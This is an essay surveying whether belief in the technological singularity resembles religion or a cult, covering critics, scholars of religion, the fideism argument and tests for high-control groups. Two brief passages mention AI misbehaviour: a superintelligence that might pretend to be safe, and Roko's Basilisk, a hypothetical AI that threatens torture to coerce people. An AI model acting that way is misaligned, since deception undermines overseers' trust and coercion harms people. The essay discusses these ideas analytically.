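Doctorow called his friend Charles Stross "the mad antipope of the Singularity". Stross had written *Accelerando* (2005), a novel in which the solar system goes through a singularity, and readers kept assuming that he believed in one. In a 2011 blog essay, "Three Arguments Against the Singularity", he said he did not. He argued that people want obedient tools and have little reason to build machines with human-like minds and motives of their own. He also expected mind uploading to cause fierce religious disputes, and he thought nobody could test the claim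 that we already live in a simulation. The argument about demand is weaker now that several of the richest technology companies name AGI as their goal, although they too want it to be obedient. In 2012 Stross and Doctorow published a comic novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds*. In 2017 Stross told an audience of hackers in Leipzig that belief in the singularity looked like a religion and probably was one.

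### Lanier, Carrico and Cegłowski

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, wrote the most serious early attack from inside the computer industry. His essay "One Half of a Manifesto" (2000) criticized what he called cybernetic totalism, the belief that people are essentially information-processing systems and that computers will soon overtake them. Lanier compared its account of the last days to earlier ideologies whose followers thought that history could go only one way. His technical objection was that software gets slower and more bloated as hardware improves, so faster chips would not produce minds. This described office software well in 2000, but it applies less to today's AI systems, which learn most of their abilities from data without programmers having to code them.

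By 2010 Lanier was more worried about what the belief did to people who held it. In a *New York Times* essay, "The First Church of Robotics", he described "a new religion, expressed through an engineering culture". He thought that people who treat machines as minds end up with a lower opinion of human minds. In a book published the same year, he remarked that the singularity resembles the Rapture in that the living can never verify either. That is true of a singularity that ends humanity or moves it to another plane of existence, but the living could verify one that is supposed to raise life expectancy by 2029.

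Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric in California, wrote about the subject for years on his blog *Amor Mundi*. He objected to what he called "superlative" talk, in which futurists take a real field, such as medicine, and replace its modest aims with an absolute, such as the end of death. The transhumanist Michael Anissimov had written that superlongevity, superintelligence and superabundance would be very hard to achieve but were "seemingly inevitable" if civilisation kept progressing. In *achievement of superlative futurology* (2009), Carrico replied that such promises offer an escape from politics, because people in a finite world want incompatible things and a machine that makes everything for everyone would spare them from bargaining. He added that loose talk about nanotechnology had made it nearly impossible to discuss how to fund or regulate the technology that actually exists.

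Carrico could also be rude. In *the funhouse mirror has two faces* (2013), he wrote of "Faith-based futurologists" who hope to upload their minds into "Holodeck Heaven". But the same post contains a good argument. A writer named Martel had explained that transhumanists think it unethical to have the technology to avoid death permanently and not use it, and Carrico asked whether it mattered that no such technology exists. Carrico also believed that the movement had more than its share of gurus and followers, but that blaming them understated the problem. He thought the problem lay in the movement's promises and would remain even without the gurus.

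The programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued for judging believers by appearances. In his 2016 talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", he raised several objections to the argument for runaway AI, then asked the audience to imagine meeting people with robes, beads and brilliant arguments, who live in a remote compound and speak in unison. Listeners might be unable to refute these people, he said, but everything in their experience would tell them they had met a cult. He thought the outward signs of AI believers deserved the same weight. In his view, these believers had found a way for atheists to have the comforts of faith by planning to build their god.

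This is sensible advice for people who often can't rebut a stranger's argument, but it is a poor way to judge whether a forecast is true, because the outward signs can change while the argument stays the same. By 2026 a Nobel laureate was saying that humanity was in the foothills of the singularity. Someone who accepts the claim from him but would reject it from a man in a robe is judging the speaker's social standing rather than the argument.

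Around 2021, the criticism began to shift to longtermism, the view that the most important thing we can do is to improve the very distant future. The philosopher Émile Torres, who had once belonged to the movement, called it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today" in *Aeon*. While Kurzweil's readers had hoped to live forever, many longtermists were more afraid that AI would kill everyone, and they had money to spend on preventing it.

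### Horgan stops laughing

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity, with contributions from Vinge and Hanson as well as from critics. The physicist Richard Jones called his article "Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture", and Horgan, in "The Consciousness Conundrum", described the singularity as a religious vision and borrowed MacLeod's phrase. Horgan's main argument was that nobody knew how brain cells encode thoughts, so nobody was close to copying a mind into a computer. He wanted engineers to work on the world's problems instead of "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies like the Singularity".

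That October, Horgan debated Kurzweil at the Singularity Summit in San Jose as the self-described "token skeptic". In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalled that Kurzweil showed an audience of hundreds slides of accelerating technologies. Horgan reminded them that science had made little headway against cancer or schizophrenia. He got a laugh by telling them that he had once become a god-like cosmic computer during a drug trip and had not enjoyed it. At the time he thought he was dealing with "a harmless cult for techies" who were too clever to worship God and worshipped technology instead.

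Horgan published the essay on 25 October 2025 to explain why the cult now scared him, giving ChatGPT and Donald Trump as his two reasons. ChatGPT had surprised him, and he no longer expected such systems to go away. Some of the richest men in the world, including Altman, Musk and Jeff Bezos, had adopted versions of the singularity and befriended Trump, who was cutting AI regulation. Horgan drew on Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* to argue that these men want more money, territory and life, and that effective altruism lets them present this as kindness to future generations. His example was Altman's remark that climate change would not be particularly difficult to address once we have a powerful superintelligence. Horgan pointed out that the data centres needed to develop one already consume energy and water.

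Horgan used the same word in 2008 and 2025, but he was making different accusations. In 2008 he accused the believers of escapism that wasted talent. In 2025 he accused them of threatening to "hijack civilization", which is hard to reconcile with escapism. His contempt for them had grown even though he had become less sure that the technology would disappoint. He still maintained that there had been no breakthroughs against cancer since 2008, which gives too little credit to the immunotherapy drugs that doctors have used since 2011. He also maintained that science's limits were as evident as ever, a claim that already looks dated after the mathematics of 2026.

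He did not allege in the essay that anyone obeys anyone else. If his villains form a cult, it has no leader or shared funds. They are billionaires who compete with one another, and one of them, Musk, has taken another, Altman, to court.

### Six charges under one word

These critics made at least six accusations between them. The table gives an early or clear statement of each and the kind of evidence relevant to it.

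| Charge | Who made it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The story has a religious plot | Forste, 1996; Doctorow, 2005 | Comparing it with religious accounts of the end of the world |
| A prophet sets dates | Horgan, on Kurzweil | Checking the predictions, and what believers do when one fails |
| No evidence can change believers' minds | A commenter on Carrico's blog, 2007 | Asking believers in advance what would change their minds, then watching |
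| The motive is fear of death | Horgan, 2025 | Measuring whether people who fear death more are likelier to believe |
| Members obey a leader | The same commenter, 2007 | Observing how members treat leaders, money and people who leave |
| The belief serves the rich | Horgan, 2025 | Tracing who pays for it and which policies it helps to pass |

Evidence for one charge may have no bearing on another. A retired engineer who lives alone, reads Kurzweil and takes vitamins because he hopes to reach 2045 may be guilty of the first four, but he has no leader to obey, and only the vitamin company profits from him. A firm that uses talk of superintelligence to win a tax break is guilty of the last, even if none of its executives believes it. Scholars of religion have studied the plot closely, but their comparisons cannot show whether a particular group bullies its members.

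Only some of the charges bear on whether a singularity will happen. A forecast can resemble a religious story, or come from someone frightened or greedy, and still be true. Fear of death probably explains much of the support for cancer research, for example, but that does not discredit the research. A record of failed dates, however, is a direct reason to distrust the next date. A refusal to consider evidence is also a reason to distrust the person who refuses, but it does not weaken the argument itself.

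The charge about death also fits some believers much better than others. Hibbert and colleagues described being frozen as "the second-worst thing that can happen to you", the worst being to die without being frozen. They reproduced an argument for it that resembles Pascal's wager: if freezing works, you live, and if it fails, you are no more dead than you would have been. People who reason like this plainly want to live. But Vinge expected the singularity and feared that it would exterminate the human race, so he is unlikely to have adopted the belief for comfort.

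The word "cult" covers all six charges. These critics offered the least evidence for the charge of obedience, although most readers will think of it first because of groups such as Heaven's Gate. Most of the critics were writing about books, speeches and arguments, and few had lived among the people they described.

### How believers answered

The ambiguity affected an argument in the comments on Carrico's blog (2007). A reader called "Utilitarian", who took the singularity seriously, had summarised Carrico's views in ten points. One was that singularitarians are "religious cultists" whose beliefs include an end of the world, superhuman beings and the shedding of the flesh. Utilitarian granted the resemblance and some similarity of motive. But he wrote that people turn to homeopathy and antibiotics for the same reason, though only antibiotics work, so telling such cases apart requires examining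 the substance of the claims.

This is a good answer to the charges about plot and motive. His opponent, another commenter, replied that no impartial examination was coming from inside the movement, "because of the cultism", and defined a cult as a group with an unchallengeable leader whom members consider infallible. This shifted the accusation from what singularitarians believe to how they behave. Utilitarian responded by naming nine prominent figures, including Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Sandberg and Minsky, and said he could not identify a guru among people who criticised one another so much. He conceded that Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had more than their share of uncritical fans.

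The opponent then told a story about a man close to the Singularity Institute who confessed on an email list in 2004 that he "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to program an AI. Nobody on the list seemed to find this strange. Utilitarian agreed that the chance of an amateur destroying the world this way was close to zero. The story is evidence that the list shared a badly mistaken view of how easy AI was to build, but not that anyone had ordered them to hold it.

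Utilitarian also said that the institute would succeed only if it attracted a large share of the world's best minds. His opponent asked whether he realised how much that sounded like "cultspeak". It did, but few cult leaders would approve of what he meant, which was that the institute needed people cleverer than Yudkowsky and that Yudkowsky's own later contributions would then be fairly unimportant.

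Yudkowsky himself addressed the charge that December in an essay called "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult". He argued that any group with an unusual goal, good or bad, will drift towards cultish behaviour unless its members keep working against it. This avoids the lazy defence that a group devoted to reason must be safe. It also treats cultishness as a matter of degree, so critics have to say how far a group has drifted, and a simple denial from members is not enough. In 2011 members of LessWrong, the site that had grown up around these essays, discussed the accusation, and some conceded part of it. Doing so in public is some evidence against the claim that they could not take criticism, although admitting a fault is much easier than correcting it.

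Utilitarian had already told Carrico's readers that he found the criticism of the words "transhumanist" and "Singularitarian" useful. He said both words were distracting, had too many syllables and sounded like identity politics, and that "transhumanist" also carried baggage. He had stopped using them under his real name, except in discussions like that one.

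## Is belief in the singularity a form of religion?

Most people who compared the singularity with the Rapture meant it as a joke or an attack. Scholars of religion have made the comparison more carefully, and some meant no insult. Whether the belief counts as religious depends partly on the definition. If a religion needs a god or a ritual, the belief isn't religious for most people who hold it. The religious-studies scholar Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, uses the historian David Chidester's wider definition of religion as the way people work out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism easily fits this definition, but so does a good deal of philosophy, and perhaps the argument over whether chimpanzees should have legal rights, so the definition can't show that singularitarians are unusually religious. It is more useful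 to ask which parts of the belief match a religious pattern, who holds those parts, and whether the match is a reason to doubt them.

### Apocalyptic AI

Geraci gives the name "Apocalyptic AI" to a group of popular science books, chiefly two by Moravec and two by Kurzweil. He compares them with ancient Jewish and Christian writings such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, whose writers expected God to very soon defeat the evil forces that made good people suffer. God would then set up a new kingdom free of evil. Because sinful human bodies were unfit for this kingdom, people would receive glorified ones and live there for ever.

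Geraci finds the same elements in Moravec's and Kurzweil's books. The ancient writers split the world into good and evil, while Moravec and Kurzweil split it into the mind, which they value, and the body, which holds it back. Both splits leave people feeling out of place. Humans learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades of thought, and Moravec considered the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst part of a person's death. The problem ends with a new world, which for Moravec and Kurzweil is a virtual one that spreads across the universe. People enter it by uploading their minds into new bodies, first robotic and later simulated. With enough computing power, the minds living there could bring back the dead by simulating them.

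*Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) adds that both stories end in two stages. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the Earth is finally destroyed. In the modern version, technology creates a paradise on Earth before it replaces biological life altogether.

The comparison is persuasive for these books. Kurzweil himself called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion. The comparison is weaker for others, such as Kevin Warwick, another author on Geraci's list, who expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. It is weakest for those who think AI may kill everyone.

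| | Ancient apocalypse | Moravec and Kurzweil | People who fear extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil powers make good people suffer | Bodies are slow and mortal | Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence |
| What brings the break | God | The evolution of technology | Developers who build one anyway |
| What people become | Immortal, in glorified bodies | Immortal, as software | Extinct |
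| Can people prevent it? | No | No | Yes, and they should |

Some people in the last column, including Yudkowsky, have also hoped for something like paradise if the machine can be made safe. They see the older pattern as one of several possible outcomes.

Geraci also claims that these beliefs "are the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". His evidence for this is weaker than his evidence for the resemblance, because people who dislike illness and death could hope to escape both without being influenced by the Book of Revelation. His best support comes from Japan, where people included robots in a sacred world that they did not expect to end soon. In Shinto, spiritual power can reside in manufactured things as well as in trees, people and gods. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro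 Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood, although he has also denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious.

The example of Japan suggests that culture influences the stories people tell about machines, but Japan is only one country, and it differs from the United States in many ways besides religion. Geraci himself asks for much more data, and says scholars have no idea how the religions of India, for example, might affect robotics there.

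Geraci also tried to measure how far the ideas had spread. In a survey he promoted on robotics websites, 30 per cent of enthusiasts had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, though people who read Kurzweil do not necessarily believe him. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci they had never discussed such claims before. He concluded that robotics research does not depend on them. He still thinks the claims deserve public debate, because they influence how governments and companies spend money. He deliberately leaves aside whether the predictions will come true.

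### The Rapture and the millennium

The theologian Cole-Turner (2012), in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, compares Kurzweil with modern evangelical writers rather than ancient writers. His main example is Hal Lindsey, co-author of *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970). In Lindsey's detailed account of the end of the world, the Rapture comes first, and believers receive bodies that do not age. Seven years of tribulation follow, then Christ's return and a thousand years of peace, in which even reptiles lose their ferocity. After a last rebellion, Christ takes apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassembles them as a new heaven and Earth.

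Kurzweil also divides the history of the universe into stages. There are six epochs, and the singularity comes at the end of the fifth. In the sixth, intelligence spreads outwards and reorganises "dumb" matter so that it can compute, until the whole universe is intelligent. Kurzweil also discusses a suggestion that civilisations that have filled their region of space might create a new universe and leave this one. This reminds Cole-Turner of the Rapture. He finds that Lindsey and Kurzweil both expect radical changes within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance.

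Lindsey and Kurzweil disagree about who brings the changes. For Lindsey, God does everything that matters, and technology mostly makes human wickedness more destructive. For Kurzweil, human technology starts the process, but people lose the leading role once machines surpass them. Kurzweil's godlike intelligence appears only at the end, unlike Lindsey's God, who exists from the beginning. Vinge is closer to Lindsey in one respect, because he thought a superhuman power might not be benevolent.

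The likeness between the stages of history in singularity writing and in religion is partly an effect of the comparison, since geologists also divide the Earth's history into stages. The prediction that the great change will come "within a generation" is a more suspicious resemblance, because nothing in an exponential curve requires the change to arrive while the person who drew it might still be alive.

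Crockford (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, treats such beliefs as a form of millenarianism, the belief in a coming sudden change that will perfect or end the present world. In the technological form, new inventions cause the change. The hopeful version resembles what theologians call postmillennialism, in which people gradually build the golden age themselves. In the frightening version, the same inventions destroy humanity or erase what makes it distinct. Crockford also notes that believers in technology regard the present world as ignorant and inadequate, whereas Christian apocalyptic writers regarded it as morally evil.

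Crockford's family is broad enough to include cryonics, parts of the eugenics movement and the fear of the year-2000 computer bug, so membership is weak evidence of whether a belief is true. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Some people expected social and economic chaos, but very few problems occurred. The fault was real, however, and programmers had spent years repairing it, so the lack of problems does not by itself show whether the fear was foolish or the repairs had worked.

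### When the date passes

Lindsey started from Jesus's saying that "this generation" would not pass away before the end, and counted from the founding of Israel in 1948. He allowed about forty years for a generation, so the end should have come by about 1988. Cole-Turner writes that when such a prediction fails, people tend to lose confidence in the specific claim but may keep the broader faith and revise the details. The first Christians expected the dead to rise within a few decades of Jesus's resurrection, and later generations modified nearly every article of faith to fit the delay. Among American evangelicals, Lindsey's timetable gave way to vaguer views like those of the pastor and bestselling author Rick Warren, who calls it futile to speculate about the date.

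The most famous study of a failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues. They observed a small group around Dorothy Martin, who expected a great flood in December 1954 and rescue by flying saucers. The book reports that when neither came, committed members sought converts more eagerly than before, to relieve the discomfort of a belief that clashed with the facts. Many writers have since treated this as the normal response to failure. In 2025, however, Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to argue that the group had sought converts before the date and gave up its beliefs soon after it, and that the researchers had interfered with the group. The prediction that singularitarians will believe more strongly if 2045 passes without a singularity therefore has less scientific support than the book's fame suggests.

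A prophecy lasts longest when nobody can show that it has failed. The Panacea Society began in 1919 in Bedford, an English town that its members believed was the site of the Garden of Eden. They thought that a sealed box of prophecies held the secret of eternal peace, and they campaigned for England's bishops to gather and open it. The bishops ignored them, so nobody tested the promise. According to Geraci and Robinson, the last member died in 2012, having spent most of her life waiting for Christ. The society's money helped set up a centre for studying millenarian movements, which held a conference on AI and the apocalypse on the society's lawn in 2018.

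Chalmers attached the condition "absent defeaters" to his argument for superintelligence. This condition could protect the argument in the same way, because a believer could blame almost any delay on a shortage of resources or a lack of interest. This protection is limited because wars, bans and shortages are public events. If two or three centuries passed with plenty of computing power, determined researchers and no superintelligence, nobody could honestly blame a defeater.

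Kurzweil has taken more risk by naming dates. When his forecast about life expectancy failed, he postponed it, which broadly fits Cole-Turner's pattern. But scientists also revise their views, so revision alone is no sign of religion. Kurzweil's new forecast can also fail, and that matters more than the fact that he revised it.

### The charge of fideism

A philosophical form of the charge needs no comparison with scripture. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, argue that people who expect a singularity hold the belief on faith, without adequate argument. The two worked out the argument in full the next year with Paul Bello. It goes roughly like this:

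1. A singularity within the next century would be a momentous event that nobody has yet seen.
2. A person can believe in such an event because of a valid argument from premises that are at least probable (rationalism), because of direct perception (empiricism) or on faith (fideism).
3. The main argument for a singularity is Good's, in the three-premise form that Chalmers gave it. It is valid, so everything depends on the premises.
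4. The first premise, that people will create human-level AI, is open to reasonable doubt, because human minds may process information in ways that no ordinary computer can.
5. Nobody can see human-level AI coming, because a sharp toddler is far better at conversation than any machine.
6. The premise is not even probable, because AI has made poor progress and believers cannot say what separates superhuman intelligence from the human kind.
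7. Believers therefore rely on faith.

The conclusion leaves open whether a singularity will happen. If it does, believers will have been right, but without good reason for their belief. Bringsjord and Bringsjord think such belief may be acceptable in religion but not in science or engineering.

Step 4 concerns the limits of Turing machines, a mathematical model of what ordinary computers can do given unlimited time and memory. Chalmers gave four replies to a related argument by Selmer Bringsjord. First, mice, apes and Einstein might all fall within those limits, so there could be plenty of room within them for something cleverer than Einstein. Second, a machine within the limits might use physical processes outside itself to build one that exceeds them. Third, there is little reason to think that humans exceed the limits. Fourth, if humans do, some natural process in the brain must be responsible,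 and engineers might exploit it too. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, written for a debate with Bringsjord, adds that no mathematical argument against computable cognition has won general acceptance. Step 4 does show that human-level AI is not certain, but few believers' views depend on its being certain.

Step 5 is weaker now than it was in 2011. The toddler was good evidence then, but today's language models can converse about almost anything. Another objection in the 2012 version was that no machine could turn a mathematical description of a simple function into a working program, a task for beginners. Vinge replied at the time that this sounded feasible with existing computers, and AI models now do it routinely. If the toddler's superiority counted against the singularity in 2011, its disappearance must count at least slightly in favour. Evidence can therefore bear on the claim,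 whatever reasons its believers had at the start.

The second half of step 6 is still a fair complaint. Chalmers defined superintelligence by comparing people with mice, and nobody has a unit for the gap. But people knew that fire was hotter than ice before anyone had a thermometer. Vinge suggested a minimal case, a program that can pass for a human in conversation and is then run much faster. Bringsjord and his co-authors had already said that speed alone would not impress them, just as they would not be impressed by aliens who played perfect chess by sheer calculation. They may be right about what deserves admiration, but a machine that did a century of ordinary research in a month would still change the world.

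Step 2 treats belief as all or nothing. Suppose someone thinks each of Chalmers's three premises is 70 per cent likely, given the ones before it. The chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, so the argument supports only about a 34 per cent chance of superintelligence. That person should not announce that a singularity is coming, but can prepare for one without relying on faith.

An opponent could also accept everything up to step 6 but deny step 7. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism*, a fideist holds that faith is in some sense independent of reason or even hostile to it. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Charlie Stross* objected that believing something without evidence is not enough to make a person a fideist. The philosopher Kierkegaard, whom Bringsjord and Bringsjord give as their example, recommended believing the absurd, whereas Kurzweil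 publishes graphs as evidence. If the graphs are poor evidence, he has reasoned badly, but he has not declared reason irrelevant.

The accusation did not trouble Vinge much. He replied that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics, and that people planning for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He thought some entrepreneurs might act on faith, and that without them there would be fewer failures but also fewer inventions.

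### What believers answer

Believers who reject the comparison with religion usually say that their idea has a physical mechanism, that it allows for disaster and that they change their minds. The mechanism is by far the best of these answers. Chalmers observed that very few of the theological forerunners of the singularity involve an intelligence explosion. Engineers can measure how much research each improvement takes to find out whether the feedback loop behind such an explosion is speeding up, whereas no such measurement could help anyone predict the Second Coming.

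But the mechanism covers only part of what Geraci describes. Uploading a mind would require brain scanning and simulation methods that do not yet exist. Raising the dead by simulation would also require information about them that mostly vanished when their brains decayed. The beliefs that look most like religion are the least supported by a mechanism, and someone who expects an intelligence explosion can drop them without weakening the argument for it.

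Belief in the singularity differs from a simple promise of heaven because it allows for disaster, but religions also have hells and tribulations. A clearer difference from religion is that people who fear extinction think human choices could prevent it. A change of mind is better evidence of openness when it means giving up a goal, as it did for Yudkowsky, who wanted to hasten superintelligence until he decided it was dangerous.

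### Does it matter where a belief comes from?

Many critics imply that a belief that looks like religion must be mistaken. Thelot (2026) comes close to saying so outright in *The AI Apocalypse*, which describes six stages of a typical story about the end of the world: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a period of trials, a moment of mortal danger, a rescue and a perfect world. Thelot argues that fears about AI fit these stages, so the warnings should matter less to policymakers and are mainly interesting as a sign of "repressed ancient anxieties".

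The stages are loose enough to fit a true warning. Thelot's example of danger and rescue is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. If astronomers found such an asteroid, their announcement would match the pattern, and a government would be badly wrong to dismiss it as an ancient anxiety. Thelot also cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 failed dates for the apocalypse, which is better evidence because it is a track record. But most of the entries come from religious traditions, so they are weak evidence about engineering. Such a list could also include only failed forecasts of human extinction, since nobody would be left to record a correct one.

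The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false merely by its origin. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom". Some scientists disliked the idea because it sounded like Genesis. In the 1960s radio astronomers detected radiation from the hot early universe, and the idea's resemblance to Genesis had no bearing on that evidence. In the LessWrong thread, another commenter similarly objected to an attempt to discredit transhumanism by its religious ancestry, calling it "guilt-by-association" with some interesting history attached.

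A debunking argument is more careful because it challenges a person's reasons for a belief without claiming that the belief is false. Its first premise is that something other than evidence explains why the person holds the belief. Its second is that this cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. If both premises hold, the fact that the person holds the belief is not evidence that it is true.

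Suppose you think an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and then learn that a well-informed friend expects it. If your friend is three times as likely to expect it when it is coming as when it is not, your estimate should rise to 25 per cent. If you then discover that your friend expects it purely out of fear of death, your estimate should return to 10 per cent. It should not fall to zero, because your friend's fear does not make the event any less likely.

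In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, thinks people imagine powerful beings who take an interest in them because they fear death and forces outside their control. He mentions that Kurzweil takes hundreds of supplements a day in the hope of living until the machines arrive. If fear explains Kurzweil's confidence, that confidence is no reason to believe him, but readers would still have to evaluate the evidence in his graphs.

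If fear of death explains belief in the singularity, hopeful forecasters should tend to predict that it will arrive just before they expect to die. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in published forecasts of human-level AI and did not find it. Fear of death may still explain some individuals' forecasts, but it is a poor explanation of forecasts in general.

Another kind of debunking argument is based on upbringing. In *Scaling the ‘Brick Wall’*, Axtell (2019) discusses how far people's controversial views depend on when and where they grew up. If Geraci is right about Japan, a Californian who expects to upload her mind might not have expected this had she grown up in Osaka. That gives her a reason to re-examine the evidence, but an engineer in Osaka who expects robots to be friendly companions has the same reason.

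Disbelief can be comforting too. People who dismiss the singularity can go on planning their careers and their children's education, confident that human minds will remain the best there are. Michael Anissimov, the transhumanist whose promises Carrico had attacked, used this against the fideism argument. He suggested that people first feel that humans are special and then look for arguments to support the feeling, such as the idea that minds go beyond Turing machines. He may have been right about the motive, but he still had to answer the idea on its merits, which he tried to do by citing evidence from cognitive science. The anthropologist Beth Singler, whose work Geraci and Robinson introduce, traces both hope and fear about AI to anxiety. If she is right, the anxiety doesn't show whether the hope or the fear is justified.

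A religious analogy can still be useful when it points to a flaw that people can check. In an essay for the transhumanist think tank IEET, the philosopher John Danaher noted that such analogies are usually meant as insults, but he made one for a different purpose. Sceptical theists say that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against a good God, who may have reasons that humans cannot grasp. Some people who fear AI similarly say that good behaviour is no evidence that a superintelligence is safe, because it might be pretending. Danaher argued that both positions have a drawback. If good behaviour never counts as evidence, no amount of observing the machine could reassure anyone. The worry about pretence may still be correct, but those who hold it should say what evidence would change their minds, such as an inspection of the machine's inner workings.

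### Churches of AI

Campa (2018), in *Il culto della singolarità*, places the singularity in a long series of Western attempts to replace traditional religion with one that is compatible with science. A few people have made the attempt openly, including Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who made a fortune developing self-driving cars at Google. He registered a church called Way of the Future with the American tax authorities, telling them it would work towards "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". In a 2017 interview with *Wired*, he asked what people would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, if not a god.

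Levandowski closed the church in February 2021 and gave its remaining money, just over $172,000, to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation. In November 2023 he announced that he was reviving it and said that a "couple thousand people" were joining him. Epstein, who reports this figure, gives no independent count and does not describe any regular worship. Even if the figure is accurate, it shows only that a few thousand people liked the idea. Epstein also writes that religion is "a dirty word in tech", so the church is unlikely to reflect what other people in the industry believe.

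Epstein considers Roko's Basilisk a larger and more influential case. In this thought experiment, posted by a LessWrong user called Roko, a future superintelligence wants to exist as early as possible so that it can do more good. It therefore threatens to torture anyone who knew it might exist and did not help create it, and this threat is meant to influence people alive today, before the machine exists. Yudkowsky removed the post and banned discussion of it, saying that it had psychologically harmed some readers. The idea resembles hell, but a story that frightened some people on a forum is not a church, and Yudkowsky tried to suppress the idea rather than preach it.

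The Order of Cosmic Engineers, which Geraci describes, was more practical. Its founders wanted to develop ways of preserving consciousness and uploading minds. One of them, William Sims Bainbridge, ran a programme at the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research. He expected technology to banish religion by supplying real rewards where religion, in his view, offered only psychological compensation. His position is awkward for both sides because he wanted much of what religions promise but expected religion to disappear once people had it.

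Mormon transhumanists see no need for religion to disappear. Lincoln Cannon, their leading theologian, believes in God and sees technology as part of God's plan. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Cannon (2011) wrote that the singularity is not itself a religion but is compatible with one. He later told Epstein that the resurrection of the dead and the singularity were "the same thing" in his mind. When Epstein compared him with Kurzweil, Cannon replied that Kurzweil would say God doesn't exist yet. An atheist could accept all of Cannon's technical forecasts and still think he was wrong about God.

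## Do singularity believers meet the tests for a cult?

A belief can resemble religion even if nobody has authority over the person who holds it. But many people take "cult" to mean a group that bullies its members, and whether singularity believers belong to one depends on how they treat each other. The evidence differs greatly between the many people who expect rapid progress in AI, the communities organised around that expectation, and a few small groups in and around those communities.

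### How "cult" became an insult

Anthropologists still use "cult" neutrally, for the beliefs and practices attached to a particular god or saint, such as the cult of Mary within Roman Catholicism. The sociological meaning grew out of the work of Ernst Troeltsch, a German theologian who divided Christianity into church, sect and mysticism. Mystics cared about personal experience and seldom organised, forming at most small, informal groups that soon dissolved. The sociologist Howard Becker named these groups "cults" in 1932, according to *Cult* in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society.

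Becker used "cult" to mean a group too loosely organised to control anyone, which is nearly the opposite of what most people now mean by the word. The Extropians' email list might have qualified.

Sociologists later used the word "cult" for any loose group with deviant beliefs, while journalists and campaigners used it for groups they thought dangerous. After more than 900 people died in 1978 at Jonestown, an American religious settlement in Guyana, few people could hear the word neutrally. Richardson (1993), in *Definitions of Cult*, traced this change and described a few scholars' attempts to combine the technical and popular meanings in a new definition, but he thought these attempts were futile. He urged scholars to avoid the word and courts to exclude it, because its meaning was confused and its associations were so negative. Jurors who hear that a defendant belongs to a cult may be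 readier to convict, even though they have learned nothing definite about what the defendant did.

Most scholars of religion now say "new religious movement" instead of "cult", but Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024) still found "cult" in newspapers, Netflix documentaries and even medical journals. They recommend asking what a speaker means by the word, since one person may have an abusive leader in mind and another only a strange belief. Whether a belief seems strange depends on what people are used to, and they remind their students that many people in Britain respect the belief that a man walked on water.

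Avoiding the word "cult" can also do harm. A woman who has escaped an abusive group may need a word for what happened to her, and a scholar who corrects her can seem to be taking the group's side. Thomas and Graham-Hyde accept that the word is useful when it helps survivors describe and recover from their experiences. They also blame their own field for failing to build better relations with former members.

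Some scholars went beyond neglecting former members and discounted their testimony. The sociologist Bryan Wilson argued in 1994 that neither researchers nor courts could readily treat them as reliable witnesses. The next year, several American scholars flew to Japan at the expense of Aum Shinrikyo, a religious group that police suspected of the nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway. One of them said that the group could not have made the gas, but it had. A habit of discounting a group's accusers makes such mistakes more likely, though neutral vocabulary did not cause this one.

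### Five tests of a high-control group

A more exact term for what most people fear is a high-control group, one that governs its members' time, money, relationships and thoughts and makes leaving costly. Several writers have published lists of warning signs. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton described eight in 1961 after interviewing people who had been through political "thought reform" in China. Steven Hassan, a former member of the Unification Church, sorts a much longer list into control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. Long lists catch too much, since an army also controls its recruits' sleep, clothes and contact with home. Five questions cover most of the common ground:

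- **Leader:** Does one person's judgement override everyone else's, with no way to remove that person?
- **Isolation:** Do members lose touch with people outside the group?
- **Money and relationships:** Does the group decide how members spend, where they live or whom they date?
- **Doubt:** What happens to a member who says that the group is wrong?
- **Leaving:** Would someone who left lose a job, a home or most of their friends?

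None of these tests is about doctrine, so a group can meet all or none of them whether its beliefs are sensible or absurd. Meeting a single test is common and usually harmless. Many companies have a domineering founder, and anyone who leaves a small town may lose most of their friends. The danger comes from the combination, because each feature removes a remedy for another. A member with a bad leader can't safely complain if the group punishes complaints, and she can't easily leave if she depends on the group for housing.

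### People who expect rapid progress

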